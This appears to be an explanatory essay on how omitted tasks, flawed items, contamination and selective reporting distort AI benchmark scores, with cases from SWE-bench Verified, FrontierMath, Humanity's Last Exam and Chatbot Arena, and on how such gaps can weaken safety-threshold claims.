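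Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, is a clearer case. Anthropic reported a score of 77.2% on the full 500 tasks, averaged over ten trials. That is above GPT-5's upper limit, so GPT-5 would have trailed even if it had solved all 23 dropped tasks. Sonnet 4.5's published lead of 2.3 points could still be due to chance, because the difference between two scores near 75% on about 500 tasks has a margin of error of roughly 5 points if the results are treated as independent.

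The range also doesn't account for how each company ran the test. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly, and Anthropic told Claude to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times. Anthropic also published a "high compute" score of 82.0% for Sonnet 4.5, which it obtained by generating several patches per task, discarding those that broke the tests visible to the model, and having a scoring model choose among the rest. That is 4.8 points above the model's other score of 77.2%, slightly more than the most that OpenAI's 23 missing tasks could have contributed.

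Two models are easier to compare when the same tasks are missing from both models' scores. Their ranking would be the same on the full benchmark if one model's lead, counted in tasks, exceeds the number of tasks missing. For OpenAI's 477 tasks, with 23 missing, this means a published lead of more than 4.8 percentage points. GPT-5 solved about 28 more of the 477 than o3 did, so it would still have finished ahead even if o3 had solved all 23 missing tasks and GPT-5 none.

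### Random and non-random subsets

The formula makes no assumption about which tasks are missing, which makes it useful when a tester drops tasks for technical reasons but nearly useless for a small random sample. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* consists of 50 tasks drawn at random from the full 500 to make testing cheaper. If a model solves 38 of them, or 76%, the formula gives a range of 7.6% to 97.6% for its full score. Because the draw was random, a standard 95% confidence interval can be used instead, and it is much narrower, at about 11 points either side of 76%.

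That margin is still wider than the worst case for GPT-5's 477 tasks. A tester who runs nearly all the tasks can get a more precise score than one who runs a random tenth, even if the few left out weren't chosen at random.

Dropping a whole category of tasks can change a score much more. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs that scores models by the money they would have earned. GPT-4.1 earned 35.1% of the money available on the main set but only 14.4% on a subset limited to writing code. The main set also includes management tasks, in which the model chooses between programmers' proposals. Based on OpenAI's dollar figures, the coding subset accounts for about $236,000 of the roughly $501,000 available, so GPT-4.1 must have earned about 54% of the money for the management tasks. The 35.1% and 14.4% scores are both correct, but the lower one is more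 relevant to a reader interested in coding.

### What happened when OpenAI ran all 500

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025) announced that the company had fixed its infrastructure and now reported on every task. The post introduced GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for programming. TechRadar's report on the launch put the new score, 74.5%, in its headline. Readers who compared it with GPT-5's 74.9% from the month before could have concluded that the further training had made the model slightly worse at coding.

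In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) listed GPT-5 at 72.8% on all 500 tasks, next to 76.3% for GPT-5.1. By that figure, GPT-5-Codex had improved on GPT-5 by 1.7 points. Claude Opus 4.1, at 74.5%, also moves from just behind GPT-5 to just ahead of it, although both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

The new figure allows a rough estimate of how GPT-5 did on the missing tasks. A score of 72.8% means 364 solved tasks. If nothing else had changed since August, GPT-5 solved about 7 of the 23 missing tasks, or 30%, compared with 75% of the others. The missing tasks would then have been much harder than average, or still partly broken. But the setup may also have changed. OpenAI specifies a particular file-editing tool for the November runs and doesn't mention the August prompt about verifying solutions. Repeated runs of the same model also differ by a few tasks.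 The 2.1-point fall equals about ten tasks, so the setup could easily account for some of it.

Epoch AI's omissions probably matter less. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard would change from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16 tasks it excludes. At least one run on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, so most of them can be solved. Excluding the 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only for a model that solved every other task and none of these.

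An omission of this size matters more as scores approach 100%. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 had 97.0% on September 1, 2026, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Those scores equal 485, 482 and 481 tasks out of 500. Four tasks separate first place from third, so a developer who left out 23 could have ranked anywhere among these three models. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and doesn't run it on new models.

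### Tasks that don't run and tasks that are faulty

A task that won't run on one company's servers may run on another's. If the company drops it, readers can't tell whether the model would have solved it. A faulty task is different because the fault affects every tester. If its hidden tests reject correct patches, a failure on it reveals little about the model, and dropping it can make the benchmark more accurate.

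OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by dropping faulty tasks from SWE-bench. It was using SWE-bench to help judge whether its models could act autonomously, one of the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, and had found that some tasks were close to impossible. For this purpose, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each. OpenAI rejected a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. It then kept as many of the hardest remaining tasks as it could and chose the rest of the benchmark at random from the others.

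Filtering the benchmark changed scores far more than leaving out 23 tasks did. GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original benchmark with the best open-source harness, and 33.2% of the new one. If the screened tasks were typical of the original set, and the chosen 500 were typical of the tasks that passed, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the rejected tasks. So some of the rejected tasks were solvable, and OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too strict.

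A tester could also double a score by keeping only easy tasks. OpenAI checked for this by grouping tasks by how long developers expected them to take, then comparing scores within each group before and after filtering. Scores rose within these groups, most clearly among the quicker tasks, which suggests that the filter removed broken tasks and not just difficult ones. The two scores are still not comparable, because the set of tasks changed while GPT-4o stayed the same.

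### The audit of 138 tasks

The filter still missed many problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) reports the results of a new audit. OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

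They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task of the first kind, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A model can fix the problem and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In one task of the second kind, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

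OpenAI audited only the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that o3 had trouble with, where flaws are most likely to turn up, and found that at least 59.4% of them were flawed. The Decoder misreported this as a share of the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because it didn't cover the other 362. Because o3 passed those tasks reliably, their tests are less likely to reject good patches, but they may accept bad ones.

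Even the minimum is well above the 5% to 10% of tasks that Brand and Denain estimated were flawed in June 2025. They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading entries on the public leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two entries had solved gave 10%. OpenAI's audit covered more than three times as many tasks and used more reviewers, so its figure deserves more weight. Both estimates depend on judgement about how much a programmer should be expected to guess. Brand and Denain, for instance, called a task invalid because its description mentioned a failure with negative hours but its tests also covered negative minutes.

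If the 82 tasks were unsolvable for a model with no prior knowledge of the answers, such a model could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Dropping the 82 tasks would have left 418, and a model that had solved 375 tasks, none of them among the 82, would have gone from 75% to almost 90%. It would be unfair to compare that 90% with another model's score on the full set, but it would arguably be the better measure of the model's ability.

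### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified altogether rather than dropping the flawed tasks again and publishing a third version. It did so because it had also found contamination, which repairing the tests would not remove.

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled the setting in its reasoning from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns, trying different ways to get them to recall it. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the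 task's ID.

GPT-5 could see the reference solutions while it asked the questions, and could have revealed some of them. OpenAI had another model check for such leaks in the strongest cases, which its staff also read. The results are convincing evidence that the three models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't measure how many points each model gained.

Later scores make the problem look worse. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found flawed. It may have memorized the fixes or learned to predict what the maintainers of these well-known projects would write. The engineers may also have called some solvable tasks impossible, and someone may have repaired some of the tests since. Whatever the mix of causes, a score that far above 83.6% isn't a simple measure of coding ability.

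OpenAI instead recommended the public split of SWE-bench Pro, which it had already been using for some months. Its contamination test had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety made the same switch for its public dashboard. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months later because of the faulty tasks described earlier.

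### FrontierMath and the two scores for o3

SWE-bench Verified is public, so outsiders could look up the 23 missing tasks and argue about them. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many at research level. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 and has kept almost all of the problems private, so when two scores for one model disagreed, outsiders had much less information to explain why.

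OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, commissioning 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of about 50, which Epoch AI arranged to withhold. No other AI developer had this access. OpenAI and Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support only on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3 and its FrontierMath score, which was the first striking result on the benchmark. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the support earlier.

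That result was about 25%, when no other model had passed 2%. In April 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%.

| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Problems | 180, according to Epoch AI | 290 |
| Model | A version of o3 from before its release | The released o3, tuned for use in products |
| Computing budget | Very high | Settings available to customers |
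| Score | About 25% | About 10% |

If the 290 problems include the original 180 unchanged, the formula for missing tasks shows that the larger problem set can't account for the whole drop from 25% to Epoch AI's 10%. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 solved, and a model that solved those 45 but failed all 110 additional problems would still score 15.5%. Epoch AI's 10% is only 29 solved, so the loss of at least 16 solved problems must have some other cause. The most likely causes are the different version of the model and the smaller computing budget, but nothing published allows a reader to separate their effects.

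OpenAI's access to the solutions does not explain the drop either. If o3 had memorized a large part of the benchmark, it should have scored far more than 10% on a set for which OpenAI held most of the answers. Access could still have helped less directly, for example if OpenAI's researchers used the solutions to decide which techniques to work on. Comparing a model's results on the held-out problems with its results on the rest is the natural check, but 50 problems are too few for a sensitive test. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, chance alone could produce a gap of about 13 points.

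In its August 2025 GPT-5 post, OpenAI published a third figure for o3, 15.8% with high reasoning and a Python tool, and listed GPT-5 at 26.3%. It did not state the number of problems. A reader who compared GPT-5's score with the one announced for o3 the previous December would have seen an improvement of about one point over eight months, while the two scores in the post differ by 10.5 points. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the choice of baseline now matters only for studying how fast AI improved in that period, where it makes a large difference.

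### Subsets of Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 as a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields. After revisions it had 2,500 questions, about 14% of which include an image. Some models can't process images, so their developers report scores on the text-only questions.

The benchmark's paper put full-benchmark and text-only scores in one table, with a note. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on all the questions, and DeepSeek-R1, which could read only text, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. By the same formula, R1's full score could have been from 7.3% to 21.3%. There is a good argument for the bottom of the range, because R1 would have had to guess on the image questions. Someone choosing a product to answer questions of every kind should count those questions as failures. A comparison of how well the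 models reason about text should use the text-only score for both.

That choice isn't available for GPT-5's missing coding tasks, because OpenAI's servers were at fault and GPT-5 might well have solved some of them. Knowing why tasks were omitted can therefore narrow the range, which is another argument for stating the reason.

Humanity's Last Exam also had faulty questions. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, and released a smaller set that had passed its checks. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong official answers, and a model gets half of the other 900 right and none of the 100, removing those 100 raises its score from 45% to 50%. A model that had memorized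 the official answers would gain less or even lose points.

The benchmark's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Even if they had taken all 1,000 unchanged from the original 2,500, a score on HLE-Diamond would be consistent with scores on the original benchmark spanning 60 percentage points.

Smaller revisions are easier to overlook because the name stays the same. In its GPT-5 post, OpenAI lists 24.8% for GPT-5 on "HLE" without tools and 20.2% for o3. It adds in a footnote that these numbers differ slightly from those in an earlier post, which used an older version of the benchmark.

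## How common is selective reporting, and is it deliberate?

There is no reliable estimate of how common selective reporting is, because nobody can count the results that developers never mention. Outsiders know about the 23 coding tasks missing from GPT-5's score because OpenAI listed them. Instead of estimating frequency, researchers have measured how much information accompanies published scores and how much a tester could gain by choosing among results.

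### What the Evaluation Cards audit counted

The largest count comes from Reuel and colleagues, who audited the results in their Evaluation Cards database as of June 4, 2026. It then held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organizations. The three headline figures have different denominators:

| Finding | Calculation | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% lack a basic setting needed for a rerun | 48,698 of 50,461 | One model, benchmark and scoring rule |
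| 98.2% have results from only one party | All but about 900 of 49,865 | One model and benchmark |
| 51.9% have clearly different scores | 94 of 181 | One model, benchmark and scoring rule, with scores from at least two organizations |

For an ordinary benchmark, Reuel and colleagues looked for only the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers) and the maximum answer length. A case fails if either is missing. For tests of agents, they also looked for the harness, the plan for the run and its limits. This is a low bar, since a tester would normally need the prompts too.

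Carelessness explains the missing settings at least as well as concealment does. The database had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, the developers' records contained essentially none of the basic settings, but the outsiders' records contained only 16.6% of them, even though outsiders usually have no model to promote. Some settings may be missing because the evaluator could not choose them. OpenAI, for example, has not let customers set the temperature of several of its reasoning models. The database can also miss a setting that a developer published separately from the score.

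The single party counted in the 98.2% figure is often an outsider rather than the developer. Of the 401 models with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge, 383 had only third-party results and 6 had only first-party ones. A leaderboard operator may run hundreds of small models that nobody else has a reason to test. Results came only from the developer in 15.1% of cases on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low figure for safety could mean that outsiders test safety thoroughly or that developers publish few scores on public safety benchmarks, and an audit of published scores can't show which.

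The 51.9% figure is the easiest to misread because it covers only the 181 groups of scores that Reuel and colleagues could compare. They flagged a group if its highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is five points for a percentage. Of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, 7.2% had a flagged difference. Many of the others had no comparable scores, presumably because the parties used different scoring rules or subsets. On MMLU-Pro, Reuel and colleagues flagged 6 of the 166 models with results from at least two organizations.

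Even a flagged difference may be harmless. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, so a difference of two questions on a 30-question benchmark is enough to be flagged. In a check of 200 names of each kind, the software that matches names across sources correctly identified 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some groups may mix scores from different tests. In one flagged case, the hosting company Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro for Llama 3.2, while the organization Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two may well have tested different models.

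Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. This figure reflects gaps in the database more than omissions by benchmark authors, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks in the database have a documentation card. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% complete for those without one.

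The audit is good evidence that readers usually can't rerun or cross-check a published score, but it provides almost no evidence about motive. If developers were choosing flattering setups, their scores should usually be higher than those of outsiders, but the 51.9% counts differences in either direction. The database also doesn't include unpublished results, so a developer who ran ten benchmarks and published the best six would appear in it with six ordinary results.

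### Meta's 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard since renamed Arena, offered a rare view of results that developers had obtained but not published. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores that work much like Elo ratings. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

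Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena without having to publish the scores. They collected about 5,800 head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025 and worked out which developers had made the anonymous models. They found 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images.

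Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say their experience submitting models prompted the study. The leaderboard's operators, then called LMArena, dispute several of the study's conclusions but not the number of Meta's variants.

### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose the 27 variants were equally good, with a true score of μ. Each measured score would still differ from μ by chance, because it rests on a limited number of votes. Let σ be the standard error, the typical size of that difference. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that all 27 are below x standard errors is Φ(x)²⁷, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single variant. The expected score of the best variant is then

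E[best] = μ + σ × ∫ x · 27 · φ(x) · Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ μ + 2.0σ,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution. So a developer who publishes only the best of 27 equal variants should expect a score about two standard errors too high. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring that far above its true value, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of 27 will.

The same thing would happen with Dose-100. If 27 versions of a model each had an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly, the standard error would be 4 points, and the best version would score about 88%.

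How much this matters on Chatbot Arena depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069. Both scores had margins of error of about 21 points, so their standard errors were about 11. A 17-point gap is ordinary noise at that precision, but four other models ranked between the two copies. With more votes the standard error shrinks:

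| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 11 | In points, if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That matches the last row of the table if the standard error is about 5 points, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. By the same calculation, the effect for Meta's 27 variants would be about 10 points, enough to raise a model's expected share of votes against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.4%. This is a small difference in quality, but it could move a model up several places where scores are close.

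Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ from each other, which the researchers chose. The objection is fair, and the simulation is weak evidence about the size of the effect on the real leaderboard.

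Real variants do differ, however, so choosing the one with the highest score also tends to select a better model. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The best measured score should then be about 22 points above the average variant. Roughly 18 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and the other 4 or 5 would be luck. LMArena similarly argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But this defense holds only if the developer releases the variant that earned the score. Meta's published entry for Llama 4 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model the public could download.

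### Was the practice secret, and has it stopped?

Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy that favored a few large companies. LMArena replies that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It adds that in 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine models before release, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI. Both accounts can be partly right. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* said that the leaderboard would list only publicly available models, so readers could have worked out that other scores stayed private. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear.

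Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, updated April 30) still allows developers to test several anonymous variants, withdraw them, and receive the results privately. If a developer then releases one of these models, its score is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. New votes reduce how much luck inflates a selected score. If Arena pools old and new votes, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would halve an 11-point excess. But the policy doesn't require the developer to disclose how many variants it tried. Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every score and a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time.

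None of this shows that Meta set out to inflate its score. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, developers commonly finish training with several candidate models and have to choose one. Testing the candidates on real users is a sensible way to choose, but selection produces the same bias whatever the developer intends. Developers may also test several variants to collect more user data. The share of prompts that Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, and its win rate on a related automated benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this benchmark uses an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

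### Choosing the tests instead of the model

A researcher with only one model can still choose which tests to report. A typical forecasting paper tests a method on three to six datasets, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity use. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets could improve a method's apparent performance. They ran thirteen methods on thirteen datasets, then looked for the combination of datasets that made each method look best.

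By choosing which four datasets to report, a researcher could make 6 of the 13 methods (46%) come first and 10 (77%) finish in the top three. With three datasets, 7 methods could come first and 12 could reach the top three. Informer and TCN, two methods based on neural networks, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but a researcher could have presented Informer as the best method on five datasets and TCN as the best on six. Increasing the number of datasets from three to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but 10 of the 13 methods could still reach the top three.

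These results have the same cause as the Arena bias. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from thirteen, so a method has many chances to look good by luck. The percentages show what a determined researcher could do, not how many researchers do it. Roque and colleagues also count random selection as cherry-picking, not only deliberate selection. The effect may be smaller for language models, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others.

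*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a blunter example from a neighboring field, time series classification. It tests a deliberately useless method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The method beat the standard one on all twenty of the datasets chosen for the comparison, but on the full archive it was clearly a bad idea. The paper also quotes a study that used 48 of the archive's 85 datasets, and notes that an outsider can't tell whether the researchers chose them before or after seeing the results.

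### Six explanations for a missing result

The same gap in a results table can have an innocent cause or a self-serving one. The documented cases in AI suggest at least six explanations, each of which makes somewhat different predictions:

| Explanation | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | No proven case; Meta's chat-tuned Arena entry is suggestive | The omitted results are worse, and the selection changes from model to model in the developer's favor |
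| Broken infrastructure | OpenAI's 23 coding tasks | Known correct solutions also fail, and the tasks return after repairs |
| Cost | The 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified | The missing tests are the expensive ones, whether or not they are flattering |
| Secrecy | MLCommons' unpublished jailbreak attacks | The same material is missing for every model, and auditors can see it |
| Relevance | Image questions for text-only models | Every model without the ability has the same gap |
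| Copying a predecessor | The 50-request AdvBench subset | The subset is older than the model and matches earlier reports exactly |

Cost explains selective reporting better for some testers than for others. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. It also cites costs of $40,000 for running nine models once on nine benchmarks and $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Such sums could easily stop a university group, but they are trivial for OpenAI or Google. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for a large developer that leaves out an automated test. It is more believable for a test that needs human experts as graders, such as GDPval.

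Copying can explain why a developer uses a particular subset, but not why someone first chose it. A laboratory could pick a subset that makes one model look good, then reuse it for the next five and cite consistency as the reason. Reuse would still limit the harm, because a subset chosen to suit an old model is less likely to suit a new one equally well.

The most useful evidence is the date on which the developer chose which tests to report. If a developer commits publicly to a list of tests before running them, and then reports them all, the results can't have influenced the list. Such commitments are rare. Reuel and colleagues found no link to one for any of the 635 benchmarks in their audit, although few sources would have had a reason to supply one in a form the database could read.

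Without a dated commitment, outsiders can check whether a developer omits the same tasks for every model. If it does, even when that hurts its results, it is probably not choosing them to look better. OpenAI passes this test, because it dropped the same 23 coding tasks for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

Having someone else run the missing part of a benchmark can help show whether a developer left it out deliberately, but a bad result isn't conclusive. Tasks that fail to run on a developer's servers may also be unusually hard, so leaving them out for that reason can still raise the score. One case is weak evidence either way, but it would be much harder to find an innocent explanation if missing results were nearly always worse than published ones across many developers and benchmarks.

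Comparing developers' scores with outsiders' scores is easier but less informative. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues write that developers often publish favorable results and leave out others. Their example is a Gemini model for which Google reported 71.8% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, while outside researchers got 65.2%. Both used prompts with five worked examples. However, neither party withheld its score. Google may have chosen a setup that favored the model, or it may have known better how to run the model.

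The strongest evidence would be a developer's internal log of every run, with dates, which would show whether the developer had seen a result before deciding to drop it. Outsiders rarely get such records. The Chatbot Arena study was unusual because the private tests took place on a public website, where other people could observe them.

### What five benchmark developers said

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who write safety benchmarks and so might be expected to know how companies use them. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. Their benchmarks covered subjects including mental health, bias and toxic language. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026.

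The interviewees often didn't know whether anyone was using their work. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". He had planned to keep improving it but gave up, partly for lack of feedback. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. He assumed any prompt would lose its value soon after publication because developers would train on it, so he gave each dataset an expected expiry date.

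Those in industry said that their own safety evaluations relied on internal tests, product usage records, user feedback, and red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system misbehave) rather than on published benchmarks. They said these methods were better suited to real decisions because the methods could keep changing with the product.

This is evidence that some scores are missing because companies don't consider the benchmarks relevant. A company that doesn't trust a public safety benchmark has little reason to run it, and if it hasn't run it, it has no bad result to hide. But the same accounts make the public record look less informative, because companies rarely share the internal tests they use instead.

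One interviewee, who had worked on evaluation for more than ten years, was more cynical. He thought companies often developed and publicized safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and that a bad score had no clear consequences. This is the most direct testimony for the marketing explanation, but it is one person's general impression, and he did not describe a company that had suppressed a particular score. Another interviewee worried that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety, but her complaint was about the quality of the benchmarks.

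Five interviews can show that these views exist but not how common they are. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional networks and social media, and they warn that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent. People proud of their benchmarks' influence might have been either less or more interested in taking part. With a sample this small, one or two different volunteers could have changed the overall impression.

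### What companies disclose about their tests

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies, though it measures disclosure and not motive. This third edition of the index scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company describes its training data or gives outsiders enough information to reproduce an evaluation. The average score was about 41 out of 100, up from 37 in 2023 but down from 58 in 2024.

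Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish a wide range of capability and risk evaluations for their main models, and were more secretive about training data, computing power and how people used their products. But the evaluation results were hard to check. Companies often said little about their methods, and only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported, which readers would need to know to judge contamination.

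The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline in openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official page, says that the team changed the indicators and set a higher bar for several. The 2025 edition also included new companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, had the lowest scores at 14 each. But new entrants don't explain the whole fall, because six companies that appeared in both editions also lost points. Their losses ranged from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, with Meta losing 29. Wan and colleagues note that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

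IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so at least one developer can disclose nearly everything. This weakens any claim that secrecy or cost makes such disclosure impractical in general. IBM and the other two companies in the top three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation that ordinary chatbot users never read. IBM's models also pose less obvious risks of misuse than the most capable models, so it may have had less reason to withhold details of dangerous-capability tests.

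Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Staff would then publish only what customers and journalists expect, which would produce a lot of selective reporting without anyone deciding to hide a bad result. This explanation is a conjecture based on five companies' positions in one year. If it is right, these companies would disclose more when customers or regulators asked for the missing details, which later editions of the index could test.

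## When does a missing subset undermine a safety claim?

Developers may leave tasks out for innocent reasons, such as broken infrastructure, but the omission can still make a safety claim unreliable. A few missing tasks can easily change the conclusion that a model is too weak to be dangerous, even though they rarely change the conclusion that a model is good at programming.

### From a score to a claim about danger

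Suppose a developer has 40 hacking tasks for a dangerous-capability evaluation and decides in advance that any model that solves at least 75% of them needs stricter safeguards. Five of the tasks won't run on the developer's servers. A model solves 26 of the other 35, or 74%, and the developer announces that the model is below the danger threshold.

The announcement depends on four inferences:

1. The model would also have scored below 75% on all 40 tasks.
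2. A model that scores below 75% on these tasks lacks the skills for a serious cyberattack.
3. An attacker couldn't get much better results from the model than the developer did.
4. A model with no more skill than this would add little to the harm that attackers can already do.

The missing tasks undermine the first inference. By the formula for missing tasks, the full score could be anywhere from 65% (26 of 40) to 77.5% (31 of 40). The model would reach the threshold if it solved at least four of the five missing tasks. If it had a 74% chance of solving each one, independently of the others, the probability of this would be about 62%. So even if the missing tasks were no easier than the rest, the announcement would probably be wrong.

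The same omission would not have undermined the safety claim at a lower score. If the model had solved 24 of the 35 tasks, or 69%, it would have stayed below the threshold even if it had also solved all five missing tasks.

Leaving out a whole type of task weakens the second inference, from the benchmark to attacks in general. Forty tasks about websites would provide little evidence about attacks on power stations. Even with all 40 tasks, a score near 75% would have a margin of error of about 13 points if the tasks were a random sample of possible attacks.

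The third inference depends on test conditions, which a developer can also leave out. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in real software. The model succeeded on 28.9% with a spending limit of $2 per flaw. It reproduced flaws in 66.7% of the programs when it had 30 attempts and no such limit. Thirty attempts at one task cost about $45, which few serious attackers would find expensive. A developer that published only the lower score would have left out the result from the condition closer to a real attack.

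No benchmark alone can settle the fourth inference. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it isn't sure how a model's help in a biology evaluation translates into real-world help.

### Showing that a danger exists, and ruling it out

One valid result can show that a model has a dangerous ability. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in real software with little human help, and in many cases turn them into working attacks, and it restricted access to the model. Anthropic had skipped some tasks in one of its cyber benchmarks, but failures on those tasks wouldn't have disproved the model's ability to attack real software.

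A success proves little if the grader was wrong, a person supplied the difficult step, or the model copied a published solution.

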